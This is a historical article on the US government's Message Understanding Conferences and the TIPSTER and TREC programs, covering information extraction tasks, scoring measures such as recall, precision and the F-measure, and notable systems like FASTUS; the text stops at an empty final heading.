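# The Message Understanding Conferences and the TIPSTER Text Program

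## The first conferences and how MUC-3 scored a system

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) were seven US government tests of information extraction, which means finding predefined kinds of facts in free text and putting them into a database-like form. They ran from 1987 to 1998. Research groups usually received sample texts and a description of the facts wanted, built a system, froze it, and ran it on texts that none of them had seen. The output was then compared with an answer key prepared by people. The conference itself came last, and only groups that had taken the test could attend, as Grishman and Sundheim point out in *Message Understanding Conference*, their 1996 history of the series.

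The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy research laboratory in San Diego, ran the conferences with support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. TIPSTER, a program of several government agencies that began work in 1991, paid for much of the later extraction research and for research on searching large document collections.

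Analysts had more messages than they could read, let alone copy into a database by hand. Language researchers had systems that might help, but no way of telling how well they worked. Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993), in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, write that before 1987 a group typically built a system and debugged it on a set of examples, some of them made up for the purpose. Nobody ran a blind test, which uses texts the developers have not seen. Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, found little agreement in the field even about what the training and test sets should be.

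### MUC-1 and MUC-2

The first conference, in May 1987, had no set task or scoring, and each of the six participating groups chose its own output format. The groups received ten short Navy reports of ship sightings and engagements, then two more at the meeting. They tried to make their systems handle the new reports and told one another what work that had required.

The participants asked for something stricter, so MUC-2, in 1989, had eight sites fill in a template, a form with one field, or slot, for each fact wanted about an event. The texts were again naval messages, full of misspellings and sentences without subjects. The ten slots covered facts such as who had acted against whom, with what instrument and with what result. Sites trained on 105 messages, practiced on 20 more and took a final blind test on five. Each site then scored its own output by hand from written guidelines, and the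 sites judged answers quite differently. In *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* (1991), Sundheim wrote that the small test and crude scoring had made it unwise to publicize the results.

Sources disagree on whether MUC-2 also introduced recall and precision, the two measures the later conferences relied on. Grishman and Sundheim credit MUC-2 with working them out, but the earlier and more detailed accounts credit MUC-3. Chinchor and colleagues call the MUC-2 scheme ad hoc and describe how the organizers of MUC-3 adapted formal measures from document retrieval. Both terms had already appeared in *Plans for a Task-Oriented Evaluation of Natural Language Understanding Systems* (Sundheim 1989), but with other meanings. Recall was the share of slots needing a fill that got one, right or wrong, so a system could have perfect recall with wrong fills in every slot.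 Precision was the share of those fills that were right.

### The MUC-3 task

Fifteen sites completed MUC-3 in May 1991, twelve from industry and three from universities. The texts were about terrorism in Latin America and came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a government office that collected and translated foreign news. There were 1,300 training texts, totaling about 400,000 words, and 100 test texts. They included newspaper stories, radio transcripts, speeches and rebel communiqués, all in capital letters.

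One fairly simple text, which Sundheim's 1991 overview prints with its answer key, reports a kidnapping in Medellín. Three armed men forced the Liberal senator Federico Estrada Vélez out of his car at a traffic light and into a blue Renault. Hours later the Extraditables, in anonymous phone calls to the police and the press, claimed responsibility. The MUC-3 template had 18 slots, and these are some of them as the key fills them for this report:

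| Slot | Fill in the answer key |
|---|---|
| Date of incident | 03 APR 90 |
| Type of incident | KIDNAPPING |
| Category of incident | TERRORIST ACT |
| Perpetrator: individuals | "THREE HEAVILY ARMED MEN" |
| Perpetrator: organization | "THE EXTRADITABLES" or "EXTRADITABLES" |
| Perpetrator: confidence | CLAIMED OR ADMITTED |
| Physical target | does not apply |
| Human target: name | "FEDERICO ESTRADA VELEZ" |
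| Human target: type | GOVERNMENT OFFICIAL or POLITICAL FIGURE |
| Location of incident | COLOMBIA: MEDELLIN (CITY) |

Some slots take a string copied from the text, others take a choice from a fixed list, and the date has to be in a standard form. Several fills also have to be cross-referenced. The confidence slot, for instance, must include the organization it is about.

A person can fill in this template in a few minutes. Much of the difficulty for a system was deciding whether a text needed a template at all. The organizers had gathered the corpus by searching for texts that contained the name of one of nine countries and a word such as "bomb" or "kidnapping". About half of the texts this search returned were irrelevant. Some used the words figuratively ("social explosion"), and many more reported ordinary crime or guerrilla warfare, which did not count as terrorism. Attacks on soldiers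 and police did not count either.

Borderline cases needed rulings, and Lehnert and Sundheim (1991) give examples in *A Performance Evaluation of Text Analysis Technologies*. Events more than two months old counted as background, which systems were to leave out. A threat to kill ten unnamed judges was specific enough to report. Civilians inside a military building remained valid targets, and their presence made the building a valid target too. Scores of such questions arose, and many were never answered. A system that analyzed an incident correctly but got one relevance criterion wrong could throw the template away and lose credit for every slot in it. Sundheim conceded afterwards that the task should have made more allowance for this.

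Systems also had to work out how many incidents a report described. Another report from Medellín, which Chinchor and colleagues reproduce, mentions an attack on a bank, dynamite thrown at a police station and a bomb in a fast-food restaurant. The correct output is two templates, because the police station attack does not qualify. To produce them, a system has to keep the damage, victims and suspects of each incident separate and recognize when a later sentence returns to an incident it has already recorded. Many developers relied on rules of thumb, such as merging two events that had the same type, target and date. Five sites named this kind of analysis across sentences as their worst problem, and no site thought it had solved it.

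The sites wrote most of the answer keys for the training texts by hand. They worked on partly overlapping blocks of texts so that they would have to settle their differences. Lehnert and Sundheim estimated that writing good keys for 100 texts would realistically take two weeks to a month.

### From filled template to score

MUC-3 replaced hand scoring with a program that put the system's template and the key's template side by side. It scored exact matches by itself and asked a person about the rest. Each fill fell into one of a few categories, which the kidnapping report can illustrate:

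| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the fill matches the key | KIDNAPPING as the type |
| Partial | the fill comes close | COLOMBIA alone as the location |
| Incorrect | the fill differs from the key | BOMBING as the type |
| Missing | the key has a fill, the system has none | no organization given |
| Spurious | the system has a fill, the key has none | the Renault as a physical target |

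If both were blank, nothing counted. Two totals then went into the measures. The number of *possible* fills is correct + partial + incorrect + missing, and the number of *actual* fills is correct + partial + incorrect + spurious. With half a point for a partial match, the definitions are:

- recall = (correct + 0.5 × partial) / possible
- precision = (correct + 0.5 × partial) / actual
- overgeneration = spurious / actual

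Recall is the share of the answers in the key that the system produced, and precision is the share of the system's answers that were right. A wrong fill lowers both because it counts in both denominators. A missing fill lowers only recall, and a spurious fill lowers only precision. The organizers added a third measure, overgeneration, to discourage systems from raising their scores by filling slots indiscriminately. A fourth measure, fallout, was a false-alarm rate that made sense only for slots with a fixed list of fills, and participants largely ignored it.

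The best worked example uses a person's templates instead of a system's. Two evaluators at the Navy laboratory each filled in templates for the 100 test texts. One of them then settled the official key, and the program scored the other's templates against it. Chinchor and colleagues report 1,254 fills correct, 61 partial, 27 incorrect, 134 missing and 65 spurious, for a total of 1,476 possible fills and 1,407 actual ones.

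- recall = (1,254 + 30.5) / 1,476 = 87%
- precision = 1,284.5 / 1,407 = 91%
- overgeneration = 65 / 1,407 = 5%

In the breakdown by slot, the evaluator's precision for individual perpetrators was 97% but recall was only 57%, because the evaluator had left out 43 of the 104 possible fills. *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor 1991) gives different totals for the same comparison, with 1,506 possible fills, 85% recall and 92% precision.

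Precision also depends on how the scorer treats a spurious template, one that a system produces for an incident not in the key. The scorer can count the template as a single spurious item or count every fill inside it. The official MUC-3 score counted only the template, though it counted every fill in a missing template. Counting every fill in spurious templates too raises the human evaluator's actual count from 1,407 to 1,425 and lowers precision from 91% to 90%.

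This looks trivial only because the evaluator produced hardly any spurious templates. Suppose a system earns 360 points on 600 fills in templates that match the key, and also produces 40 spurious templates with ten fills each. Its precision is 360/640, or 56%, under the official MUC-3 method, but 360/1,000, or 36%, under the stricter one. The 1991 scoring therefore penalized systems only lightly for producing many spurious templates. Sundheim (1993), in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, acknowledges that the MUC-3 measures had implicitly encouraged groups to pursue higher recall in this way, and MUC-4 made the stricter method official.

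MUC-3 also had no single score by which to rank systems. In 1991 Chinchor wrote only that one might become possible. MUC-4 introduced it in 1992 as the F-measure, which came from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on information retrieval. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula as given in *Evaluation of Information Extraction Technologies* is

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets how much weight recall gets relative to precision. With β = 1 the two weigh the same and F is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). The human evaluator's 87% and 91% combine to 89%. For balanced scores like these an ordinary average would do just as well. The difference shows when a system is lopsided: 100% precision with 10% recall averages 55%, but its F-measure is 18%. A system can't buy a good score by answering only the easiest questions. Even so, recall and precision remained the official measures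 at MUC-4, according to Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*.

### What the scores showed

The leading systems at MUC-3 produced roughly 40 to 50% of the expected data, with a precision of 55 to 65%. No system exceeded 51% recall. Averaged over all sites, recall was 25% and precision 54%, but the recall figure is weaker than it looks. Lehnert and Sundheim cite reports from the February 1991 dry run that a system might reach 15% recall from default guesses alone, such as naming whatever terrorist group the text mentioned. Systems did much better on some slots than others, and on the type of incident the best had 70 to 80% recall and 80 to 85% precision.

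The human scores of 87% and 91% overstate how well people would do under the systems' conditions, so they are a poor basis for concluding that the best systems had reached about half of human recall. Before filling in any slots, the two evaluators had agreed on which texts were relevant, how many templates each text needed and what type of incident each template described. These were among the hardest decisions the systems faced. The official key also drew on both evaluators' drafts, so the evaluator being scored was marked partly against their own work. The evaluators were also responsible for the key and had several days to spend on 100 texts. Lehnert and Sundheim doubted that an experienced person would exceed 85% recall against a fixed key, and thought the true figure might be much lower. The gap between people and machines was surely large, but nobody had measured it properly.

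When the organizers recomputed the 1989 MUC-2 results with the new method, the MUC-3 scores were about half as good as the MUC-2 scores. They still concluded that there had been significant progress, because the task had become so much harder. Sundheim called the comparison "necessarily crude", and it depends on a judgment of how much harder terrorism news is than naval messages.

The organizers also hoped to learn which techniques worked. Ten of the systems did some grammatical or semantic analysis of sentences, and five relied on word patterns or statistics alone. Systems that parsed tended to score higher. Lehnert and Sundheim report that the top eight by combined recall and precision all used natural language processing. They also report that, among systems built around full grammars, the ones that did well could extract some information from a sentence they couldn't fully parse.

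This comparison is limited evidence, partly because some systems were less finished than others. Three of the five pattern-matching groups had meant to add a linguistic component but ran out of time. The groups also put in different amounts of work. Hughes Research Laboratories, whose system learned from the training texts, spent three person-months on MUC-3, while General Electric, New York University and the University of Massachusetts each spent more than a person-year and finished near the top. The term "parsing" also covered very different methods. One high-ranking system had a 6,000-word dictionary, no formal grammar and no parse trees, while a close competitor had a 60,000-word dictionary and a parse tree for every sentence.

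It is hard to separate such causes with a test that scores only output. Chinchor and colleagues describe one attempt to isolate them, which scored only the slots that depended on apposition, as in "Msgr Gregorio Rosa Chavez, auxiliary bishop of San Salvador". Two sites also ran their systems on texts in which plain sentences of the form "X is the president" replaced the appositions. The organizers expected scores to rise, but recall fell by about 5 points and precision by 9. Both systems turned out to skip sentences built on the verb "to be", since these rarely held anything useful.

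### Could the differences be luck?

With only 100 test texts, a gap of a few points between two systems might mean nothing. The usual statistical tests assume a known distribution for the scores, and nobody knew the distribution here. Chinchor and colleagues used approximate randomization instead, which gets by without one:

1. Compute the actual difference between two systems, say in precision.
2. For each of the 100 texts, flip a simulated coin. On heads, swap the two systems' results for that text.
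3. Recompute the difference between the two shuffled systems.
4. Repeat this 9,999 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the actual one.

The significance level is the number of shuffles that match or beat the actual difference, plus one, divided by 10,000. If 99 shuffles do, it is 0.01. The reasoning is that if the two systems were equivalent, it should not matter which result carries which system's name.

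Their own example shows that the test detects a consistent advantage across texts. System A gets 15 of 20 fills right on each of 50 relevant texts, a precision of 75%. System B does the same except on one text, where it gets none right, so its precision is 73.5%. Shuffling A's and B's results always leaves one of them with the bad text, so the difference is always 1.5 points and the significance level is 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. System C gets 18 of 20 right on every text. Shuffling A's and C's results nearly always shrinks the gap, so the significance level is close to zero.

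At the strict 0.01 significance level, MUC-3's scores distinguished 93 of the 105 possible pairs among its 15 systems. Of those 93 pairs, 33 differed in both recall and precision, and 60 differed in only one.

That holds for these 100 texts. The test doesn't show whether they were a fair sample, and there is some reason to doubt it. Of the 128 filled templates in the key, at least 30 described the same real event as another template. Some events also appeared in both the training and test texts. The word "Jesuits" was a very good predictor of MURDER because so many reports concerned one particular attack. A system that had learned this association would score well in May 1991, but the association wouldn't help it with the next year's news.

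Adapting a system to other news or to another subject took a lot of work in any case. The median site had spent 10 to 11 person-months preparing for MUC-3, some of it on reusable tools. Chinchor and colleagues thought that this effort, more than limited recall, might keep such systems from being used in practice.

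## From MUC-4 to MUC-7: one large task is divided into smaller ones

MUC-4, in 1992, kept the terrorism task, so returning groups could build on their earlier work. The template grew from 18 slots to 24, partly because the organizers split slots that had each held two facts. Scoring became stricter. The scoring program now penalized every fill in a spurious template, and it paired a system's template with one in the key only if their contents matched to some minimum degree. At MUC-3 it had paired templates however poorly they matched, which could hide the fact that they described different incidents.

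Because the task had changed little, Sundheim could compare the two years directly. The organizers converted the 1991 output of eleven returning systems to the new format and rescored it under the new rules. On average, recall rose by 8 points and precision by 11. Once spurious templates counted in full, developers had worked hard to suppress them, which explains much of the gain in precision but not the gain in recall.

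MUC-4 also tested whether systems had merely learned the events of one period. Alongside the usual 100 test texts, the organizers used 100 from late 1988, earlier than nearly all the training texts. The average F-measure was 32% on these and 31% on the usual set. However, the 1988 texts were easier, since only 48 were clearly relevant, against 65 in the usual set, and fewer described several incidents. This may have masked a drop in performance caused by the change of period.

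### SRI replaces its parser with patterns

SRI International, a research institute in California, made one of the largest gains after replacing TACITUS, its MUC-3 system, with a completely different one. TACITUS parsed whole sentences with about 160 grammar rules, translated them into logic and looked for the interpretation that best explained them. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues report in *The TACITUS System* that it had the highest precision of any site at MUC-3 but only 25% recall. The parser got 33% of a sample of 131 sentences completely right. It took 77 seconds to parse one 27-word sentence.

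The replacement, FASTUS, was a series of finite-state automata. Each automaton reads a sequence one item at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It can't keep track of clauses nested without limit, which English allows, so researchers had tended to dismiss the method for difficult language problems. But SRI's group estimated that only about 10% of a terrorism report mattered for the template, and saw little point in working out the grammar of the rest.

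Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *FASTUS*, follow one test text through the system. In its opening sentence Alfredo Cristiani, El Salvador's president-elect, condemns the killing of the attorney general, Roberto Garcia Alvarado, and accuses the FMLN guerrillas of the crime. FASTUS processed it in four steps:

1. It checked the sentence for trigger words, of which it had 253, and would have dropped the sentence if it had found none. The developers usually picked the rarest word in a pattern as its trigger, such as "hostage" rather than "take" for "take someone hostage".
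2. It cut the sentence into short phrases, such as "Attorney General", "Roberto Garcia Alvarado" and "accused", without deciding how they fit together. It mistook "killing" for a verb here, an error so common that the developers had written patterns to get around it.
3. It compared the sequence of phrases with 95 patterns. The pattern "killing of [human target]" produced a killing with Garcia Alvarado as the victim. The pattern "[government official] accused [organization]" produced an incident of unspecified type with the FMLN as the suspected perpetrator. To connect Cristiani with "accused", the program skipped the words in between.
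4. It merged the two incidents, since their types, dates and locations did not conflict. The result was one killing with a victim and a suspect.

Merging could also produce serious errors. Later in the same text, Garcia Alvarado's driver escapes unhurt, and guerrillas bomb the home of the vice president-elect, Francisco Merino. FASTUS merged the two events as if Merino were the driver. It had information that a driver and a vice president-elect must be different people, but the merging step did not check the table containing Merino's title. Two bad merges caused 7 of the 25 errors in this text.

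FASTUS processed 100 texts in less than 12 minutes, compared with 36 hours for TACITUS, so the developers could change a pattern, rerun the training texts and see the effect almost at once. In their first full test, on May 6, 1992, FASTUS scored 8% recall and 42% precision. Three and a half weeks later it scored 44% and 57% on the same held-out texts. In the official test its recall was 44% on both the usual texts and those from 1988, with precision of 55% and 52% respectively. Only General Electric's system did significantly better, and it had been in development for more than five years.

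This weakens MUC-3's tentative finding in favor of parsing. SRI did much better on nearly the same task after it stopped parsing whole sentences. But SRI had also had another year with the training texts, and nobody gave TACITUS the same attention, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. General Electric's system, which had analyzed sentences in much more depth at MUC-3, also stayed ahead. And two systems with little or no linguistic processing barely improved, though their developers could not spend much time on them. FASTUS could do without a full account of how noun and verb phrases combined, but it depended on recognizing them reliably, so I think it would be too strong to conclude that grammar didn't matter.

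Hobbs and colleagues were pleased but uneasy. They concluded that the task was much easier than anyone had thought, and that competition makes everyone work on the easiest problems first. The linguistic problems that FASTUS bypassed were still unsolved, and the researchers expected to need solutions for harder tasks.

### MUC-5 and the cost of a new task

MUC-5, in 1993, was much more complicated. It covered two subjects, international joint ventures and the manufacture of electronic circuits, each in English and Japanese. The joint venture task alone had 11 kinds of template with 47 slots, and its documentation was more than 40 pages long.

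The templates now pointed to one another. A single flat form had been awkward when an attack had several victims, each with a name, an occupation and an injury. At MUC-5 an event could point to a separate template for each participant. This was a sensible change, but the organizers also asked for a great deal of detail. Grishman and Sundheim, in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, reprint an article about a company that Bridgestone Sports had set up with two partners to make golf clubs in Taiwan. A complete answer included:

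- the four companies, with their nationalities and any other names, including the misspelling "Bridgeston Sports"
- the new company's capital, with a standard code for Taiwanese dollars
- a two-digit industry code for golf clubs
- each partner's share, where the article gave 75% and 15% for two of them and left "the remainder" for the system to calculate

The official measure changed as well, from recall and precision to the error per response fill:

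error = (incorrect + 0.5 × partial + missing + spurious) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

For the human evaluator at MUC-3, this measure would be 256.5/1,541, or 17%. Chinchor and Sundheim wanted developers to concentrate on their remaining mistakes and to see wrong fills separately from missing and spurious ones. In practice, the new measure ranked the MUC-5 systems in the same order as the F-measure did.

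The best overall result was 57% recall and 64% precision, which Grishman and Sundheim called quite impressive. This gives an F-measure of about 60%, matching the top score that Sundheim later listed for Japanese joint ventures. The top score for English joint ventures was 53%.

Most sites had worked on MUC-5 for six months, and the groups with TIPSTER contracts for much longer. Few customers could justify paying one or more developers for half a year every time they wanted a new kind of fact. Much of the work was also useless outside the task. Code that turned "golf clubs" into the right industry number would not help a system identify who had bombed an embassy. It was also unclear whether groups were getting better at the underlying language problems, because they spent so much of their time on the details of the template.

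### Four tasks at MUC-6

DARPA called researchers and officials together in December 1993 to plan a different kind of test. The group wanted extraction components that would be immediately useful in any subject area, systems that developers could move to a new subject in weeks, and more work on "deeper understanding", since many systems now relied on matching local patterns. The resulting 1995 test had four tasks, and sites could choose which to enter.

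The named entity task served the first aim. Systems had to mark every name of a person, organization or place in a text, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages. Even this occasionally took some understanding of the text. The sample article said that an advertising executive had lost 60 pounds, and a common mistake was to mark the 60 pounds as British money.

For the template element task, systems collected basic facts about each person and organization. In one passage an executive hopes for a partnership with Coca-Cola, and the next sentence mentions word from Coke headquarters in Atlanta. The correct template is:

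| Slot | Fill |
|---|---|
| Name | "Coca-Cola" |
| Alias | "Coke" |
| Type | COMPANY |
| Descriptive phrase | none |
| Location | Atlanta (city) |
| Country | United States |

To fill in the template, a system has to recognize that the two names refer to one company. These templates were also meant to make systems easier to adapt to new kinds of events. People and organizations appear in almost every kind of event, so a group could write the code for them once and reuse it.

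The old event task survived in smaller form as the scenario template task. The organizers announced the subject, changes in corporate management, only four weeks before they distributed the test texts. One sentence reports that Peter Kim was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson, and the context shows that the new employer is another agency, McCann. The answer key breaks this down as follows:

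| Template | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Succession event | the post, "vice chairman, chief strategy officer, world-wide", at McCann |
| Change of personnel | Peter Kim is coming in, is already on the job, and came from an outside organization |
| Person | Peter Kim |
| Organizations | McCann and J. Walter Thompson |

Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* reports that only two systems produced anything recognizable as this event. A common problem was the lack of a rule linking "hire" to a change of management. The best answer incorrectly listed Kim as vice chairman of WPP Group, the parent of the company he had left.

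### The attempt to measure understanding

The planners had in mind three tests of deeper understanding. Systems would link expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference), identify the sense of each word, and identify the grammatical relations within each sentence. In 1994, volunteers tried out all three tests on a short newspaper article and had trouble with each.

Word senses came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Some of its distinctions were so fine that the annotators could not apply them consistently. For grammatical relations, the annotators needed a new ruling on almost every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases. The committee dropped both tests. Extraction systems could mostly work without either kind of analysis, because few of them built full grammatical structures, and a word is less likely to be ambiguous when all the texts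 are about one subject.

Coreference seemed more important and easier to fix. The committee first dropped part-whole and set-member relations and kept only identity. Even so, Grishman and Sundheim found it remarkably hard to write precise and consistent guidelines, and admitted that computational linguists should have expected this. It was unclear, for example, whether "company" in "a company spokesman" refers to the company, or whether two expressions can corefer if the first doesn't refer to anything in particular. The rules linked a name to a description set off by a comma but not to the title in "chief executive Scott McNealy". More than a tenth of the links in the final key were optional. When two people annotated the same 17 articles, one reproduced the other's links with only 80% recall and 82% precision.

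Scoring also needed a new method, because a system can link the same expressions in different orders and still be right. The scorer therefore compared groups of expressions and counted the links needed to join them. If a text mentions Mr. James four times, three links are enough to join the mentions. A system that finds two separate pairs has made two of the three links, so its recall is 2/3. Both links are correct, so its precision is 100%.

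### What MUC-6 found

| Task | Top results | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 96% recall, 97% precision | F-measure 97% |
| Template element | 75% recall, 86% precision | 93% recall, 93% precision |
| Coreference | up to 63% recall and 72% precision | 80% recall, 82% precision |
| Scenario template | 47% recall, 70% precision | about 83% |

The named entity task was the clear success. The best system essentially matched the human annotators, and half of the 20 systems had F-measures above 90%. But the test was small and fairly easy. It had 30 articles, all from the Wall Street Journal, where capital letters mark most names. The MUC-3 and MUC-4 texts had all been in capitals. When SRA, whose system was the best, ran it on an all-capitals version of the test, recall fell to 85% and precision to 89%.

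The template element scores show how much harder it was to attach facts to the names. Systems did well on people, where they needed little more than the name and a title such as "Mr.". They did worse on organizations. The best system found only 38% of their descriptive phrases, with 51% precision.

Most systems reached 40 to 50% recall and 60 to 70% precision on events after about a month of preparation. This was comparable with the best earlier results, so the new format addressed part of the objection to MUC-5. However, all but one of the teams included people who had taken part in MUC-5. MUC-6 also did not test whether someone less expert than a system's developers could adapt it in hours or days, as customers wanted.

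The event scores were also close together. Sundheim reports that the test could not clearly separate the systems into more than two ranks, and that even a difference of 15 points might not be significant. Grishman and Sundheim suspected that many sites had solved the same "easy" cases and got stuck on the same hard ones. Most systems now used a cascade of patterns much like that of FASTUS, so they could be expected to succeed and fail on similar cases.

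This is plausible, but similar totals don't establish it, because two systems can each find half the facts without finding the same half. Testing the explanation would require comparing their answers event by event, which Grishman and Sundheim said still had to be done. The sample article gives mixed evidence. Nearly every system missed Peter Kim's appointment, which fits the explanation, but no system did best on all three of the article's events.

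### MUC-7 and the tests in other languages

Eighteen sites took part in MUC-7, in 1998, eight of them from outside the United States. The organizers added a template relation task, meant as a step between collecting facts about entities and reconstructing whole events. It covered who works for an organization, what the organization makes and where it is. One text mentions Capt. Dennis Gillespie, the commander of Carrier Air Wing 11. A system had to produce a template for Gillespie, another for the Navy, and a third recording that the Navy employed him.

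Marsh writes in *TIPSTER Information Extraction Evaluation* that the organizers hoped this step would improve performance on events. The new event task covered launches of rockets and other vehicles. Sites again had a month to prepare, and only five attempted it. In the sample article, a Chinese rocket carrying a television satellite explodes seconds after takeoff, a setback for Rupert Murdoch's plans in Latin America. *MUC-7 Evaluation of IE Technology* (Marsh and Perzanowski, 1998) reports F-measures of 98% and 91% for two human annotators on this article. All but one of the systems scored between 36% and 41%. Systems also made some basic errors on the same article in the template element task, such as labeling Murdoch as an organization or the satellite company Intelsat as a person.

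Name finding had meanwhile spread to other languages. *The Multilingual Entity Task (MET) Overview* (Merchant, Okurowski and Chinchor, 1996) describes an informal, anonymous trial in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, with results comparable to those for English at MUC-6. The top F-measures were about 94% for Spanish, 93% for Japanese and 85% for Chinese. A second test, held with MUC-7, gave 91% for Chinese and 87% for Japanese. These scores are high, especially as many developers were not fluent in the languages. The decline in Japanese doesn't necessarily mean that the technology got worse, because the second test used training texts about air crashes and test texts about launches.

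### Why the event scores do not form a trend

Chinchor, in *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2*, lists the approximate top score for each task. These are F-measures in percent, except where the table gives recall and precision:

| | Named entity | Coreference | Template element | Template relation | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-4 | – | – | – | – | 56 |
| MUC-5, English | – | – | – | – | 53 joint ventures, 50 circuits |
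| MUC-5, Japanese | – | – | – | – | 64 joint ventures, 57 circuits |
| MUC-6 | 97 | recall 63, precision 72 | 80 | – | 57 |
| MUC-7 | 94 | 62 | 87 | 76 | 51 |

The figure of 64 for Japanese joint ventures conflicts with Sundheim's 60.

Event extraction may have improved over these six years even though the scores in the last column do not show it. Each new subject had its own template and its own difficulties, and preparation time fell from many months to one. Sundheim points out that nobody had a good objective way to compare the difficulty of two tasks, but still thought it reasonable to infer some progress from MUC-6, since its best system at least matched the top scores on three of the four MUC-5 tasks after much less work. That seems to be fair evidence that systems had become easier to build, but weaker evidence of how well a system would do with unlimited time.

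Comparisons within the other columns also need care. MUC-7 added vehicles and places to MUC-6's template elements, and relative dates such as "last week" to the named entity task. Its English texts also switched from air crashes in training to launches in the test.

The scoring itself may have lowered the event results. *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends* (Chinchor 1998) describes a "linchpin effect", in which one mistake makes a system lose points in several places. In the Peter Kim example, a system with no rule for "hire" lost the fills for the post, the person and both employers.

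## TIPSTER, TREC and the attempt at shared software

By MUC-5, the conferences had become TIPSTER's extraction test. DARPA began planning TIPSTER in June 1989, just after MUC-2. Crystal (1993) writes in *TIPSTER Program History* that MUC-2's promising results helped prompt the plan. Six government organizations shared the planning, and DARPA, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency provided most of the money.

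### A method copied from speech research

Most of the planners knew a lot about language processing and about what analysts needed, but little about how DARPA ran its programs. Prange, in *Evaluation Driven Research*, recalls that they envied DARPA's speech program for its momentum and its steady technical progress. Prange, a Defense Department official, was one of them. They put the success down to evaluation-driven research, which means organizing research around shared tasks and regular scoring. Nobody tested this explanation against others, and Prange grants that the speech program surely had many reasons for doing well. In late 1989 and early 1990 the planners broke the method down into parts they could copy:

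- a clear final objective for the whole program
- a series of tasks that lead toward it
- an agreed measure for each task, and regular tests
- enough training and test data, prepared for that particular task
- several leading research groups willing to take the tests and discuss their failures openly
- a budget lasting several years, to pay for the data, the tests, the workshops and a core of research groups

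Prange saw nothing revolutionary in this list and thought that success depended on how a program carried it out. A task should be too hard to solve easily, but not so hard that nobody tries. It should also allow more than one technical approach, because researchers work harder when they believe that theirs is the best. The measures have to be simple enough for analysts and managers, show sponsors progress over time, and give researchers enough detail to fix their systems.

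The main danger is that whatever a program measures will get most of the attention, even if the real problem lies elsewhere. Prange illustrates this with the old story of a man who drops his watch across the street but looks for it under a street light because the light is better there. MUC-5 arguably had this problem, since groups spent months on template details such as industry codes.

### Three phases and a late start on the data

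| Phase | Dates | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| I | September 1991 to September 1993 | better methods for document detection and information extraction, in English and Japanese |
| II | April 1994 to September 1996 | a common software architecture and demonstration systems |
| III | October 1996 to October 1998 | further work on all of these, plus summarization |

The opening workshop took place in September 1991, according to Altomari and Currier's *Focus of TIPSTER Phases I and II*. Crystal gives September 1992, but this must be a slip, because 1991 fits the program's other dates. For example, the first TREC conference took place in November 1992, two months after TIPSTER's 12-month evaluation.

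The agencies first chose three contractors for detection and three for extraction, and later added one more for each. According to Harman, in *Document Detection Summary of Results*, the four detection contractors were the University of Massachusetts, Syracuse University and the companies HNC and TRW. Okurowski, in *Information Extraction Overview*, lists the extraction teams:

- Bolt Beranek and Newman
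- General Electric with Carnegie Mellon University and Martin Marietta
- New Mexico State University with Brandeis University
- the University of Massachusetts with Hughes

TIPSTER's sponsors realized how big a job preparing the data was only after they had begun, so they were still working on it when the contractors started their research. Prange writes that the data should ideally be complete before the research starts. The sponsors struggled to produce enough data and keep it consistent, especially for extraction. Even trained people found extraction hard. Okurowski cites experiments in which analysts had an error rate of about 30% after several months of practice.

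Detection suffered too. At the 12-month evaluation NIST, the government's standards agency, could run only half of one of the two main tests, because the data was late and there were few training examples. After two years only seven Japanese test questions were ready, too few to compare the two contractors working in Japanese.

In early 1992 a technology program funded by Congress added more than $5 million to TIPSTER's funding. Prange credits this money with getting the data finished to the planned standard. It also helped pay for the two extra contractors and for TIPSTER's first operational prototype, the HOOKAH project at the Drug Enforcement Administration.

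### TREC and the need for a bigger collection

In 1990, analysts mostly searched for documents using Boolean search, which combines keywords with operators such as AND and OR. Merchant's *TIPSTER Program Overview* lists its faults. It missed many relevant documents and returned many irrelevant ones. It didn't rank the results, so a good document was as likely to be at the end of the list as at the beginning. Users also had to think of every variant spelling themselves.

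Researchers had tested their statistical systems for ranking documents only on small collections. The Cranfield collection, heavily used since the 1960s, contained 1,400 abstracts and 225 queries. The largest publicly available collection had 11,429 documents. Nobody knew whether the methods would still work on a million full-length texts. Harman writes in *Overview of TREC-1* that some ideas that seemed bound to help, such as searching for phrases, had repeatedly shown no benefit on the small collections but might on a larger one. Even groups that used the same collection had made no concerted effort to compare results.

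TIPSTER therefore opened its detection tasks to outsiders in a companion evaluation, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST ran. The 25 groups in the first conference received about 740,000 documents, including newspaper and newswire articles, computer magazines, government notices and short scientific abstracts.

TREC had two main tasks, each with 50 test cases. In *ad hoc* search, a system answers new questions from a fixed collection, as when a researcher uses a library. In *routing*, it checks new documents against a fixed set of questions, like a news clipping service. For routing, the groups also received older documents known to be relevant to each question and could use them to tune their systems.

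NIST called the questions topics. In the early years each was about a page long and included the criteria for a relevant document. For Topic 121, the relevant documents were obituaries of prominent Americans who had died of an identified type of cancer, excluding obituaries of only one or two lines. It was the hardest of its set of 50, and the TIPSTER systems found only 13 of its 55 known relevant documents.

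Each group turned the topics into queries for its own system, by hand or automatically. At TREC-1 the automatic queries did about as well as the manual ones. This was encouraging because Boolean systems needed trained users, but the topics were page-long descriptions that few users would write. When the University of Massachusetts used only the one-sentence summary in each topic, the share of relevant documents among its first 100 fell from 49% to 27%. TREC-3 participants complained that the topics were unrealistically long. NIST cut them to one sentence for TREC-4, which caused trouble for both manual and automatic systems, and then went back to a longer form.

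### How pooling works

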